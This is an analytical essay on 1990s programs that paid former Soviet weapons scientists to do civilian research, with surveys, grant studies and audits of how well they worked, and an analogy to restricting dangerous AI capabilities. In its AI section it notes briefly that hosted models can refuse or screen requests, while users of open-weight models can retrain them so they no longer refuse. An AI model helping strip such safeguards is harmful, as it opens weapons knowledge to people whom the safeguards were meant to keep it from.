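# What Efforts to Stop Weapons Scientists Selling Their Expertise Teach About Restricting Dangerous AI Capabilities

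## The sale of weapons expertise and the programs set up to prevent it

When the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, it left behind tens of thousands of scientists, engineers and technicians with working knowledge of missiles or of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Their pay had collapsed, and Western governments feared that some of them would sell what they knew to Iran, Iraq, North Korea or a terrorist group. Over the next decade, the United States, Europe, Japan and Russia ran programs that paid these people to do civilian research, while other programs helped the new states control what left their territory. Today, someone who wants to make a weapon may be able to ask an AI model instead of hiring a scientist. Companies and governments are trying to prevent this, and as in the Soviet case, they must keep dangerous knowledge from people they may not be able to identify.

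### What happened to the scientists

Soviet leaders had built a science sector larger than their economy could support and given it high prestige, according to the National Research Council's *An Assessment of the International Science and Technology Center* (1996), written by an American committee that visited 13 of the institutes. Almost all the money came from the central government, and many of the best engineers worked for the ministries in charge of nuclear weapons and missiles. Funding began to fall as early as 1985. By the mid-1990s many institutes received only 25 to 50 percent of their 1980 budgets and often left salaries unpaid for months. Managers at Arzamas-16, one of the two main nuclear weapons design centers, told the committee that their state funding was about a quarter of its pre-1991 level.

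Figures from the Ioffe Institute, a physics institute in St. Petersburg, show the effect of such a fall. In 1991 it spent 25 percent of its budget on salaries and 40 to 50 percent on research and equipment. In 1995 salaries took 65 percent, and research and equipment 5 to 7 percent. Even so, salaries were tiny, with a mid-level researcher in Russia earning about $100 a month. A diplomat quoted in The Moscow Times's *Russian Nuclear Sites Safety Refuted* put a top nuclear scientist's pay at about $143 a month, and added that people who had spent almost their whole lives in closed cities could now travel much more freely. The successor states also cut or ended funding for the old biological weapons institutes, and thousands of scientists there had too little work or none, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Preventing Proliferation of Biological Weapons*.

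Directors of some institutes told auditors from GAO, the investigative arm of the US Congress, that about half their staff had left within two years of the Soviet collapse, most of them junior scientists, technicians and support staff. This suggests that the people with the most valuable knowledge stayed in badly paid jobs.

Nobody knew how many such people there were. Officials quoted in GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001) estimated that 30,000 to 75,000 senior weapons scientists had worked in the Soviet institutes. In January 1992, Robert Gates, then director of central intelligence, told the Senate that nearly a million people had a part in producing nuclear weapons but only one or two thousand could design them, according to the Heritage Foundation's *U.S.-Russian Cooperation Can Reduce Nuclear Risks of Soviet Breakup*. The size of the problem depended heavily on which of these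 groups a buyer would want.

### Why governments were afraid

The countries feared as buyers needed different things. Gates (1992), in *1992 Congressional Hearings*, told a House panel in March that Iran was seeking a nuclear weapon but was unlikely to have one before 2000 "barring significant technical input from abroad". Iraq's nuclear scientists still had their expertise after the Gulf War. Obtaining fissile material, the plutonium or enriched uranium that a bomb needs, would dramatically shorten Iraq's path to a weapon, although it might want foreign help with missiles. North Korea was building plants that could produce fissile material without outside input. Gates was not discussing Soviet scientists in these passages, but on his assessment they could have helped Iran's nuclear program most.

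People worried that weapons scientists would sell their expertise before there was any known case of it. In February 1992 James Baker, the US secretary of state, visited a weapons institute in the Urals and spoke about "brain drain", as the problem was usually called. The Los Angeles Times, in *Former Soviet Nuclear Lab Seeks U.S. Aid*, quoted an official there named Nikitin, who said that nobody had left and that he knew of no job offers from abroad. He thought that talking about brain drain was giving people the idea. His word is not strong evidence, since an official seeking American aid had reason to vouch for his colleagues and a scientist with a secret offer had reason to keep quiet. But it does show that the programs began as a precaution.

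### The programs

Germany proposed an international program in 1991, and in February 1992 the United States, Germany and Russia jointly proposed the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow. The European Community then took Germany's place, and Japan joined. On November 27, 1992, the four parties signed an agreement in which they promised weapons scientists "opportunities to redirect their talents to peaceful activities".

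Opening the center took another fifteen months. Members of the Supreme Soviet, then Russia's parliament, objected that diplomatic immunity would let the center's staff spy without being prosecuted and that its auditing rules would let foreigners into highly sensitive sites. President Yeltsin dissolved the parliament in October 1993, before it had ratified the agreement. The four parties then signed a protocol that let the center operate provisionally, and it officially opened on March 2, 1994.

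Ukraine was reluctant to join a center in Moscow, so it signed a separate agreement with the United States, Canada and Sweden in 1993. The resulting Science and Technology Center in Ukraine, in Kyiv, began funding projects in 1995 and worked in much the same way as the Moscow center, on a smaller scale. By March 2001, funders had put $283.2 million into the Moscow center's projects and $45.3 million into the Kyiv center's. The United States provided nearly half of the total.

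The US Department of Energy, which runs the American nuclear weapons laboratories, started its own program in 1994 and renamed it Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention in 1996. The program aimed to supplement scientists' salaries in the short term and create lasting private-sector jobs for them in the long term, according to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007). The department later required each project to have an American company as a partner, hoping that business would eventually take over from government. Few projects had made that transition when Parrish and Robinson reviewed some of the larger American programs in *Efforts to Strengthen Export Controls and Combat Illicit Trafficking and Brain Drain* (2000).

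The Nuclear Cities Initiative followed in September 1998. Russia had ten closed nuclear cities, which appeared on no public map until 1992. About 760,000 people lived in them, and some 122,000 worked in key nuclear enterprises. Russia wanted to shrink the complex, and its officials thought this would require 30,000 to 50,000 new jobs. The initiative tried to attract business investment to the cities rather than pay scientists directly. According to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2001), the Department of Energy bought computers, backed small-business loans, and helped with business plans and the search for investors. The work began in three of the ten cities. The initiative ended in September 2006, when the agreement behind it expired and the two governments did not renew it.

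### One grant, from proposal to bank account

*Science in the Pursuit of Peace* (Alessi and Lehman, 1998) describes the steps a typical project went through at the Moscow center. Alessi was the first American member of the center's board and Lehman chaired the board, so they knew the procedure well, but they were also arguing for a bigger budget.

Suppose a team at the nuclear weapons institute in Sarov, formerly Arzamas-16, wanted to do civilian research with colleagues at several other institutes. The team wrote a proposal that listed each member's name, specialty and experience. The proposal went first to the Russian government, which could block it and which certified that the people listed were weapons scientists. The center then checked the paperwork and sent the proposal to the governments on its board.

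Three groups in Washington reviewed each proposal. Officials from the Departments of State, Defense and Energy looked for conflicts with American policy, such as an institute that was working with Iranian scientists in a sensitive field. Advisers from the US national laboratories judged the science and counted the weapons scientists on the team, because the United States would be a project's sole funder only if at least half the team were weapons scientists. A third group checked whether the research could help someone build a weapon. It rejected a proposal for a rocket designed to launch several satellites at once, because the same technology could launch several warheads.

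Most proposals got no American money. Before the March 2001 board meeting, the State Department reviewed 148 proposals, found that 92 met its criteria, and funded 31. The board met two or three times a year to approve the proposals selected for funding. Center staff then agreed on a detailed workplan and budget with the project team, and work could begin once the center's executive director signed the agreement. In 1998 the average project cost about $320,000 and lasted 30 months.

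The scientists filled in timesheets, and every quarter their institute sent the center a financial report. Only after checking the report did the center deposit each person's pay in that person's own bank account. A senior weapons scientist received $20 to $22 a day, free of tax, when the average Russian wage was about $4 a day. The center counted 220 working days as a full year. Half of that, 110 days at $21, comes to about $2,300, or nearly twice what a mid-level researcher earned in twelve months at $100 a month. (The comparison is rough, since the salary figure is five years older than the grant rate and describes less senior people.)

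The bank account mattered because taxes and institute charges reduced money that was paid any other way. Such money rarely raised anyone's pay, even under a new contract, because the institute used it to cover wages it already owed. The center was exempt from tax, and it capped the institute's share for overheads such as heat and electricity at 10 percent. Directors could still offset some of a grant by moving the holder's ordinary salary to colleagues, which the National Research Council says they sometimes did to keep pay roughly equal.

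### The reasoning behind the payments

The funders hoped to reduce both scientists' need to sell their knowledge and their desire to do so. Pay addressed the need, while the desire was harder to change. But the National Research Council argued that loss of standing could also push a scientist toward a hostile government, and that grants that came with international recognition showed scientists that their work was still useful.

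This only works for people whose price is low. Alessi and Lehman acknowledged this ("Some people have their price") and claimed only that the center had prevented a large-scale loss of expertise. They assumed that most weapons scientists preferred to stay at home and would do so if they could feed their families. The funders also expected the need to end as Russia moved to a market economy, and in the mid-1990s the United States planned to phase out its contribution by 2003.

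The founding agreement's goal was redirection, which means moving weapons scientists into lasting civilian work so that they have no need to sell what they know. Most grants were closer to engagement, paying for a short joint research project without requiring a change of job. A typical grant covered about half of a scientist's time, and the center's founders recognized that a year or two of support would not permanently change a scientist's career. They also did not ask scientists to give up weapons work for their own government, and some members of Congress objected that American money might therefore be supporting the Russian military. The National Research Council's committee found no evidence that grants had paid for military work, but American reviewers took the risk seriously enough to consider whether a project would keep a weapons institute open that might otherwise have cut back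 its research.

### Five steps of a sale

The expertise a weapons scientist can sell is know-how, meaning knowledge of how to make something work, whether or not anybody has written it down. Part of it is tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and cannot fully put into words, such as a technician's sense that a process is going wrong before any instrument shows it. Five things have to happen for a sale of know-how to end in a weapon.

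1. Somebody who has the know-how must be willing to sell it. The two science centers and Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention acted here, by paying scientists, and so did the Nuclear Cities Initiative, by trying to create other jobs.
2. The seller must make contact with a buyer. No program had this as its main purpose, but several touched it. Reviewers turned down institutes that worked with countries of concern, and Congress barred Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention from paying any scientist or institute found to have had dealings with such a country about these weapons.
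3. No effective barrier must stop the deal. The main barrier is export control: a rule that requires a government licence before listed goods, software or know-how go to a foreign country or person. American agencies helped the new states to write such rules, train officials and equip borders.
4. The knowledge must pass from one person to another. A scientist can emigrate, but can also consult on a short visit, send documents or teach. Export controls can reach this step too where they cover know-how, and in US law they cover some conversations that never cross a border.
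5. The buyer must turn the knowledge into a working result, which depends on its own staff, equipment and materials. This ability is called absorption. Paying scientists does nothing about it, though controls on equipment and materials do.

Most of the effort aimed specifically at expertise went into the first step. Border equipment did little to stop the spread of know-how. The United States bought radiation monitors for Moscow's main international airport and the port of Astrakhan, but they could only detect materials such as smuggled uranium, not what a passenger had learned. By 2000 the worry had partly shifted from scientists emigrating to scientists teaching. Parrish and Robinson pointed to foreign students who were learning missile technology at Russian universities, and noted that scientists who received grants could still work on something else at the same time.

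A sale of expertise fails if any one step fails, which makes it easier to prevent but also makes the prevention programs hard to judge. No large exodus of scientists to the feared countries came to light in the 1990s. The grants may have worked, few scientists may ever have wanted to go, or buyers may have been unable to find them or use them. Officials at the Moscow center admitted to Parrish and Robinson's team that they could not easily prove the center deserved the credit.

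### Getting expertise from an AI model

The AI models discussed here are programs trained on very large amounts of text and other data to answer questions, write software and carry out tasks on request. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which store what the model has learned. How a customer gets access to that knowledge depends on who holds the weights.

Usually a company runs the model on computers it controls and sells access through a chat application or an interface that lets customers' own software send requests. Customers open an account and pay a subscription or a charge based on use, though some access is free. Their questions go to the company's computers, where the model produces answers that are sent back. The weights never leave the company. Because every request passes through its systems, the company can train the model to refuse some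 questions, filter requests and answers, ask customers who they are, and close accounts.

The developer of an open-weight model, by contrast, publishes the weights, and anyone can copy them, run them on their own or rented computers, and alter them. The developer does not see users' questions and cannot recall copies people have already made. A user with some technical skill can retrain the model so that it no longer refuses.

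A buyer who can get the knowledge from an AI model, whether through a provider or by downloading it, no longer needs to find a scientist who is willing to sell. A provider can still screen every question, but nobody can do so once the model has been downloaded. In both cases, the buyer still has to put the knowledge into practice, which means somebody must get the materials and do the work by hand, including the parts that the people who wrote the model's training texts never managed to put into words.

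## Surveys and a grant study: did money change what scientists would do?

The grant programs assumed that a weapons scientist with a decent income would not sell weapons expertise, but for a decade hardly anyone checked. In the PONARS Eurasia policy memo *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, Deborah Ball and Theodore Gerber wrote that they had seen no evidence that the programs worked, and little systematic work on how serious the threat still was. They ran their own survey to gather some evidence. A Russian sociologist had already surveyed the nuclear and missile cities, and an economist later measured how grants affected scientists' careers, though mostly among people who did not work on weapons.

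### Poverty and willingness in the closed cities

For *Russia's Nuclear and Missile Complex*, Tikhonov (2001) surveyed staff in five nuclear cities (Sarov, Snezhinsk, Seversk, Zarechny and Trekhgorny) and at three missile enterprises (in Miass, Votkinsk and Korolev). The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, commissioned the work. Tikhonov specialized in migration, had studied the closed cities several times during the 1990s, and could enter areas still off limits to Western scholars (RFE/RL, 2001).

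More than 62 percent of employees in the nuclear cities earned under $50 a month. Three days of work on a Moscow center grant paid more than $50. Fifty-eight percent of the experts had taken second jobs because they needed the money, and 89 percent said their living conditions had declined since 1992. Fourteen percent wanted to work outside Russia, and 6 percent were interested in moving "any place at all". One respondent did not see why the destination mattered as long as the job paid, since "I will be working, not robbing or killing".

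Fewer people at the missile enterprises reported hardship. Twenty-eight percent had needed second jobs, and 67 percent said economic conditions had worsened. Yet 25 percent wanted to emigrate, and 21 percent said they would work in another country's military complex.

A smaller share of people wanted to go abroad in the nuclear cities than in the missile cities, the opposite of what we would expect if poverty were the main reason for leaving. The comparison is loose, because wanting to work abroad is not quite the same as wanting to emigrate, and because the two kinds of city had different histories. The nuclear cities had been almost totally isolated, and residents had once needed official permission to leave, while the missile cities grew up in or near open cities. People who had spent their careers in isolated cities may have found it harder to imagine living elsewhere, or may have expected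 the authorities to stop them. Still, the numbers are hard to reconcile with a simple rule that worse pay makes people more willing to leave.

The 21 percent figure is the closest Tikhonov came to measuring readiness to sell weapons expertise, but it is a loose measure because "another country" could mean France as easily as North Korea. When Carnegie announced the study, it described a "high potential" that a significant percentage of the experts might sell their services to would-be proliferators, which goes well beyond what the respondents had said. The survey also did not test the grant programs. None of its twenty chapters is about Western grants, so it describes how badly off and restless these people were without showing whether a grant made any of them less so.

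### Grant holders and everyone else

Ball and Gerber (2005), in *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, made the comparison that Tikhonov had not. Ball was a security analyst at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, and Gerber was a sociologist at the University of Wisconsin. In 2002 and 2003 they surveyed more than 600 physicists, biologists and chemists at 20 Russian institutes. The State Department paid for the survey, through its program for the Moscow science center, to find out what its support for Russian science was achieving.

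The Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?* summarizes a December 2004 lecture in which Ball presented the results. Half the respondents had received Western grants, 12 percent had applied and failed, and 38 percent had never applied. About a fifth of all respondents would consider moving to a state such as Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea to work in their field. The share was 12 percent among Western grant recipients and 25 percent among everyone else. Western grant recipients were also less willing to go than scientists who had received only Russian grants. Older scientists, women, and people who lived in or near Moscow were less willing too. Experience of weapons research made no difference.

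The lecture summary puts the overall share at 21 percent, which does not fit the other numbers. If half the sample had grants, the total should be

0.50 × 12% + 0.50 × 25% = 18.5%.

Rounding cannot account for this, since even the most favorable rounding brings the total to only about 19 percent. For the total to reach 21 percent, grant recipients would have to make up about 31 percent of the sample instead of 50. The abstract of the published article gives the share as "one-fifth", which is compatible with either total, and neither the abstract nor the summary explains the discrepancy. Ball and Gerber may have weighted the answers or calculated the overall share from a different set of respondents. The summary may also contain a mistake, since it names the wrong journal for the article. The discrepancy does not much affect the main finding that roughly a fifth of these scientists were willing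 to consider such a move, and that grant recipients were about half as likely to be willing as the rest.

### Did the grants cause the difference?

"The programs work", Ball told the audience. With around 300 people in each group, chance is a poor explanation for a gap of 13 percentage points. If every answer were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 7 to 19 points. Colleagues at the same institute probably think alike, so the true interval is wider, but it would have to be about twice as wide to include zero.

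The problem is that the grants weren't awarded at random, because scientists had to apply for them. Those who already hoped to build a career on Western contacts were more likely to apply, and they were presumably also less interested in working for North Korea, with or without a grant.

The funders then chose among the applicants. American reviewers turned down institutes that worked with countries of concern, which kept some of the scientists with the strongest ties to those countries out of the grant group before anyone surveyed it. Reviewers also favored good science, and good scientists had better job options elsewhere. Ganguli's *Who Leaves and Who Stays?*, a study of over 15,000 Russian scientists, found that those who emigrated to the West were among the more productive. Scientists with a real chance of a job in the West had little reason to consider working in a country like Iran,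 whether or not they received a grant.

The Moscow center gave preference to weapons scientists, but this probably did not bias the comparison. In this survey, weapons scientists were no more or less willing to go than their colleagues, so the preference could not have produced the gap by itself.

Comparing the recipients with the failed applicants could have helped to answer this, because both groups had wanted a Western grant. That would remove the difference between people who apply and people who don't, though not the effect of the funders' choices. But the 25 percent figure combines the failed applicants with people who never applied. There were also only about 70 failed applicants, so if a quarter of them had said they would go, the margin of error would be about 10 points in each direction.

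Scientists with Russian grants had also found research money in a system that now depended much more on competition, yet they were more willing to leave than those with Western grants. This counts against the idea that grant recipients were just abler or more energetic people who would have stayed anyway. It also suggests that something other than income mattered, perhaps the international recognition that the National Research Council had stressed. But the result could be explained equally well by people who lean toward the West applying for Western grants.

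Grant recipients who knew that the State Department was paying for the survey, and who hoped for another grant, also had a reason to hide any interest in working in Iran. If some did, the grants would look more effective than they were, and the true share of willing scientists would be higher than a fifth.

The grants probably caused some of the 13-point gap, though the survey cannot show how much. It would be strange if extra income and foreign colleagues made no difference to anyone.

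The survey also did not reach the people governments had worried about most. The Ministry of Atomic Energy, which ran the nuclear weapons complex, would not let the researchers into its institutes, so they surveyed scientists elsewhere whose work could be relevant to weapons. The bomb designers in Gates's estimate would have worked at the closed institutes. Tikhonov did get into the nuclear cities but did not compare people with and without grants. Neither survey can therefore show whether Western money changed the intentions of the people who designed nuclear weapons. Parachini, Mosher and colleagues (2005), in a briefing for the RAND Corporation, argued that skilled technicians, retirees and key support staff were also part of the threat.

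### Why willingness is not a sale

Ball and Gerber's figures cover scientists who would consider a job in their own field in a country such as Syria. Such a job might involve weapons, but a biologist could also have been thinking of a university or a hospital laboratory, so the figures don't measure willingness to build weapons. People answering a questionnaire can also easily overlook that taking a real job there would mean leaving family and friends, in some cases breaking the law, and perhaps never being able to come home.

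A willing scientist also needs an offer. If a fifth of the 30,000 senior weapons scientists at the low end of GAO's range were willing to consider such a move, that would be 6,000 people, far more than the number known to have tried. Alexander Pikayev and Jon Wolfsthal, who wrote the introduction to Tikhonov's report, knew of only one attempt by a large group. In 1992, missile experts from Miass, a city Tikhonov later surveyed, boarded a plane for Pyongyang before somebody stopped them. Pikayev and Wolfsthal had no concrete evidence of any other cases, although there were unconfirmed reports that three experts from a former Soviet country had defected to the Taliban in 2000. Dawn's *Leftover nuclear nightmares* (2001) quotes Pikayev as saying that many scientists had left the closed cities, but "they left for the West".

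So stated willingness greatly overstates how many scientists went abroad to work, though it could still understate how many sold their expertise. Both surveys were about working abroad, but Pikayev and Wolfsthal pointed out that a scientist could send information from home by computer, fax or phone, which would be very hard to detect. A scientist who would hate to live in Iran but would happily answer an Iranian engineer's questions for money could count as unwilling. The surveys also missed anyone who had already left for good.

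In Ball and Gerber's survey, women and older scientists were less willing to go to a country of concern. In Ganguli's records of actual emigration to the West, women and older scientists were also less likely to have left. The match suggests that people answered the survey with some thought for what they might do. It also suggests that the survey largely measured a general readiness to move abroad, which many young researchers have and which is weak evidence that they would help a dictator build a bomb.

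Most respondents said they felt a strong moral responsibility for how others used their research, and a majority approved of limits on weapons researchers' right to work abroad. Sixty-one percent thought Western grants had encouraged Russian scientists to do more work with non-military applications. They were giving opinions about what other people were doing, so this is weak evidence that the grants redirected anyone's work. But given the answers on responsibility, another reason so few scientists are known to have gone may be that most did not want to, at any salary a buyer was likely to pay.

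### A grant rule that worked like an experiment

The best evidence on the effects of grants comes from a program that had no official connection with weapons. In December 1992 the financier George Soros promised $100 million to support science in the former Soviet Union. The following year, the foundation he set up began giving $500 each, about a year's salary, to scientists who were publishing basic research. Some scientists earned as little as $7 a month, and many recipients later said they had used the money for living expenses.

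Ganguli (2017), in *Saving Soviet Science*, studied these grants, which went to more than 28,000 people. Comparing recipients with everyone else would have had the same problem as the Ball and Gerber survey, because better scientists get more grants. But the foundation wanted to pay people within months, so it skipped the usual review and set a simple rule. Anyone who had published at least three articles in approved journals since 1988 could get the money by applying and signing a statement that they meant to spend most of 1993 on their research, had earned no more than $1,000 in 1992, and had not worked abroad for more than three months that year.

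Ganguli (2011), in a working paper also called *Saving Soviet Science*, explains how this rule makes a causal estimate possible. For example, two physicists of about the same age both live in Moscow, and each has published three articles, two of them in 1992. The first physicist's other article came out in 1988 and the second's in 1987, so only the first qualifies for the grant. The difference in publication year is unlikely to reflect any important difference in ability or ambition, and nobody could have timed an article to qualify because the program did not yet exist in 1988. If the careers of many such pairs diverge after 1993, the grant is the likely reason.

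Ganguli ordered scientists by the year of the earliest of their three articles and looked for a sudden jump at 1988, a method economists call a regression discontinuity design. The sample came from a database of journal articles, which also provided each scientist's later publications and addresses.

Qualifying for a grant did not guarantee having one, since not everyone applied. There were also some errors in matching names to the list of recipients. At the cut-off, the share of scientists with a grant rose by 15 percentage points, to about 25 percent. Over the years 1994 to 1997, the average number of publications rose at the same point by about 0.4. If the grants alone caused that rise, then the 15 percent of people whose status changed must account for all of it, so the effect per grant is

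(jump in publications) ÷ (jump in share with a grant) ≈ 0.4 ÷ 0.15,

or roughly 2.6 extra articles. A fuller calculation, which allows for trends on each side of the cut-off and for personal characteristics, gives 1.9 extra articles. Scientists just below the cut-off published 1.7 in those years, so the grant more than doubled output. From 1998 to 2002 it added another 2.9 articles to a base of 1.9.

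The grant also kept people in science. Half of the scientists just below the cut-off published at least one article between 1998 and 2002, and a grant raised that share by an estimated 40 percentage points. Ganguli found this effect only outside Moscow, which makes sense because $500 bought less in Moscow and scientists there had more opportunities for other jobs and grants.

Two checks support the method. Later publications did not jump at a false cut-off, where scientists on both sides qualified for the grant. Ganguli also repeated the analysis for a period ten years earlier, when there was no grant program, and found no sign of an effect.

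The exact sizes of the effects are less reliable. Dividing by 0.15 multiplies any error in the original jump by nearly seven, and an increase from 50 to 90 percent in the share who stayed in science seems very large for $500. The estimates also apply only to people near the cut-off, who published little compared with the leaders of their fields. Comparing everyone who just qualified with everyone who just missed, whether or not they had a grant, gives a more cautious estimate of about a 20 percent increase in articles per year. That is a lower bound on the effect of a grant, since many people who qualified never got the money.

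The effect was greatest in 1999 and 2000, long after the $500 from 1993 would have been spent. Ganguli suggests that the grant helped some scientists stay in science through the worst years, when leaving might have been permanent, and that it may have brought prestige or signaled that more funding would follow. If so, a small payment at the right moment can have a disproportionate effect. This is encouraging for the weapons programs, whose grants were larger and lasted longer. But those grants also came with timesheets, audits and political vetting, and went to different people.

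### What the Soros grants show about leaving

The results on emigration are much less clear, and there was never a strong reason to expect the grants to reduce it. Five hundred dollars could remove the need to leave, but it could also help pay for the move. Ganguli found no significant effect across the whole sample. Among scientists in Moscow who were still publishing, a grant lowered the emigration rate by 32 percentage points. That result comes from splitting the sample, and the more cautious comparison did not confirm it, so it only weakly supports the idea that grants prevent brain drain. The abstract of the 2017 article repeats the findings on publications and staying in science but does not mention emigration.

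A second Soros grant may have helped people leave. The foundation gave about 2,000 top scientists $1,000 each to divide among their research teams. The team leaders published more afterward and seem to have been more likely to emigrate, probably because keeping up their research at home kept them attractive to employers abroad. The Moscow center's grants could have had a similar effect, since they put weapons scientists in touch with foreign colleagues. Whether that would have mattered depends on where the scientists went. Many of those who left the former Soviet Union moved to the United States, Israel or Western Europe, and a weapons scientist who takes a civilian job there is no longer available to Iran.

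None of these outcomes is a sale of weapons expertise. The Soros grants went to scientists with a record of open publication, mostly at the Academy of Sciences and other institutions for basic research. Applicants needed three journal articles, a rule that would have excluded many warhead designers because they worked in secret. The fear that hostile states would hire scientists was part of the background to the program, but weapons knowledge was not one of its selection criteria.

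The grants succeeded most clearly at keeping people in science, but for weapons scientists that is a mixed result. Someone who leaves research to run a business stops practicing the skills a buyer would want. A grant leaves a scientist less in need of money, but it also keeps those skills fresh, which makes the scientist more useful to a buyer.

Ganguli identified emigrants only by the foreign addresses on their published articles, and counted anyone who stopped publishing as having left science. The data also can't distinguish a scientist who joined a secret foreign weapons laboratory, and so published nothing, from one who stayed in Russia and took a job outside science.

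## What auditors found when they checked the programs

Ball, Gerber and Ganguli studied scientists, but other reviewers examined who received the programs' money, how much work they did for it, and whether they found civilian jobs. The first major review was favorable, but it relied mostly on conversations. Later reviewers were harsher, partly because they checked payment records and job counts.

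### A favorable first review

The National Research Council's committee concluded in 1996 that the Moscow center had achieved its main objective of offering weapons scientists civilian work. The committee relied on the center's governing board for the scale of the program. The board had counted about 12,500 scientists and engineers who received at least some pay from grants. The committee itself met about 100 scientists at the 13 institutes it visited. They seemed capable and energetic, they were doing civilian research, and they now earned enough to survive where they were. The committee inferred that they were less likely to emigrate, except perhaps to Europe or the United States.

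The finding about civilian work is well supported, because the committee could see the projects and question the people doing them. The inference about emigration is weaker, because the committee talked to people who had grants and presumably hoped for more, and it had no comparable group without grants. Some of their institutes got between 10 and 50 percent of their budgets from the center. One grant holder told the committee that the center was "not corrupt". That was strong praise in Russia at the time, but it isn't evidence that anyone had lost interest in foreign offers.

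The National Research Council committee thought the center could reduce scientists' incentives to sell their expertise but could not stop a determined spy. In its conclusion, it warned that one or two people like Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who gave the Soviet Union secrets of the wartime American bomb project, could do serious damage.

### Where the money and the time went

In February 1999, GAO auditors reported that the Department of Energy's Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention program had spent $63.5 million by June 1998. Only 37 percent of the money had gone to institutes in the former Soviet Union, and most of the rest had gone to the department's own laboratories. Nobody knew how much had reached the scientists, because taxes and institute charges came out first. The program had given weapons scientists research work but had not turned that research into lasting commercial jobs.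 Officials did not always know how many people they were paying or whether these were the key scientists, and some recipients were still working on Russian weapons. The auditors had looked at 79 projects and 15 defense institutes.

Congress then limited the American laboratories to 35 percent of the program's funds. It also banned payments to anyone still working on chemical or biological weapons and to anyone who had never worked on weapons of mass destruction.

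The Nuclear Cities Initiative had a similar problem. By December 2000 it had spent $15.9 million, 70 percent of it in the United States, according to GAO. Its 26 projects employed about 370 people, mostly part-time, while Russia wanted at least 30,000 new jobs. Most of the scientists among them were still paid by the Russian government to work on weapons. About half the projects were not meant to create jobs for weapons scientists, and paid for things like medical equipment and school exchanges. The department argued that these projects would make the cities more attractive to investors, but none of the industry officials GAO interviewed said they would be more likely to invest as a result. The department also attributed the spending in the United States to start-up costs, which is reasonable for a program barely two years old but does not explain why it funded projects that weren't meant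 to create jobs.

The science centers in Moscow and Kyiv did better. In 2001, GAO examined 35 of their projects at nine institutes and found that center staff were monitoring the projects as required. Defense Department auditors had found errors in timesheets, but the scientists had usually worked more than they claimed. The worst violation officials in Kyiv could recall was by a scientist who had charged for time spent in the hospital and paid the money back.

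But this careful monitoring covered only a small part of most scientists' year. Of the 6,544 senior weapons scientists on American-funded projects in 2000, nearly half worked on them for 50 days or less, and three quarters for 100 days or less. Only 207 worked 200 days or more. The project agreements gave auditors no right to ask what the scientists did with the rest of their time, or for whom. The auditors also had to announce visits 20 to 35 days in advance. The State Department replied that keeping track of scientists outside the projects would be impractical, which is probably true. Still, a scientist could have spent 50 days a year on a cancer drug and the other 170 working days advising a foreign missile program, and the department would have had no formal way of finding out.

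No one could tell what share of senior weapons scientists the centers had reached, either. The State Department said that anecdotal evidence suggested about half. By the centers' own count, funders had together employed about 21,000, which is between 28 and 70 percent of the total, depending on which estimate of the total is used. Four biological institutes under the Russian Ministry of Defense had never submitted a proposal. American officials particularly wanted to reach these institutes because they were unsure what Russia intended to do with its biological weapons capability.

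### The 2007 audit

GAO reviewed Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention again in 2006 and 2007, when the Department of Energy was reporting that the program had supported more than 16,770 scientists and created 2,790 long-term private-sector jobs. The auditors examined 207 of the program's 929 projects, including all 50 that the department linked to commercial successes in its latest annual report. They chose projects by criteria such as location, cost and type of institute rather than at random, and GAO acknowledged that the results do not necessarily hold for the whole program. They could get or reconstruct a reliable list of who had been paid for 97 of the projects. They also interviewed officials from 22 Russian and Ukrainian institutes.

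Those 97 projects had paid 6,453 people, 54 percent of whom claimed no weapons experience. The department's rule was that at least 60 percent of each team should have weapons experience from before 1991, and 58 of the projects broke it. At least 972 of the people paid were born in 1970 or later, so they were at most 21 when the Soviet Union dissolved.

Weapons scientists received a somewhat larger share of the money than the head count suggests. People who claimed no weapons experience received $10.1 million of the $25.1 million paid out, or about $2,900 each, while everyone else received about $5,000 each. Presumably the weapons scientists did more of the work, and other people were added to their teams. Some teams grew or changed a great deal after officials had approved them. One project to find new biological compounds listed 27 people in its proposal but paid 152. Another, to develop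 straw-fired boilers in Ukraine, paid 24 people, only five of whom were on the list the department had reviewed.

All of these findings depend on participants declaring their own weapons background, which their institute's director and a government ministry then certified. The Russian government refused to hand over résumés, and three officials from American laboratories said that Russian law forbade them even to ask. Some weapons scientists may therefore not have declared their experience, as Department officials argued about a project on which Defense Department auditors had found that 90 percent of the team lacked weapons experience. GAO answered that nothing had stopped the same people from declaring their experience to the organization that paid them.

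Mistakes went the other way too. An American laboratory official was confident that a $250,000 project supported former biological weapons scientists, until the Russian project leader told GAO that the institute had never done any such research. The department canceled the project within the month. Weiner (2011) points out in *Spotting Nuclear Weapons Scientists* that it is hard to tell whether somebody is a weapons expert and harder to tell whether that person is inclined to sell their expertise.

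The job figures were less reliable. The department took them from a survey of American companies and foreign institutes, and nobody checked the answers. One company official had estimated the number of jobs by dividing what the company spent at Russian and Ukrainian institutes by the average salary of an engineer in its Moscow office. Nearly a third of the 2,790 jobs were part-time. At the Institute for Nuclear Research, which the department credited with 350 jobs, officials could account for no more than 160, most of them part-time. A project on thorium reactor fuel supposedly created 510 jobs, but a separate Department of Energy contract had paid for more than 400 of them. By the time of the audit, the thorium project employed no more than 12 people.

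GAO also found that the department had no plan for ending the program. The department based its target of 17,000 scientists on a 1991 estimate that 60,000 weapons experts were at risk, although by 2006 it accepted that the number had fallen to about 35,000. It was funding 35 projects at 17 institutes that the State Department considered able to manage without American help. Officials at 14 of the 22 institutes said they now paid salaries regularly and saw little danger of anyone leaving for a country of concern. Many of them worried instead about losing people to the West, and officials at 10 institutes said the program helped them recruit and keep younger scientists.

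### The Department of Energy's reply

The Department of Energy accepted most of GAO's recommendations but rejected its overall assessment. The department said that GAO had drawn broad conclusions from a sample that could not support them, and that payment data for all projects showed that most participants had weapons experience and had received most of the money. GAO doubted that anyone could have analyzed all those records in the time allowed for comments.

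GAO and the department could both be right about the numbers. The 97 projects GAO reviewed covered about 38 percent of the 16,770 people the program had paid, and 2,981 of the people in those projects claimed weapons experience. Weapons scientists would be a majority of everyone paid if they made up a little over 52 percent of the people outside the sample, which is possible. But a bare majority would still be well short of the department's 60 percent rule.

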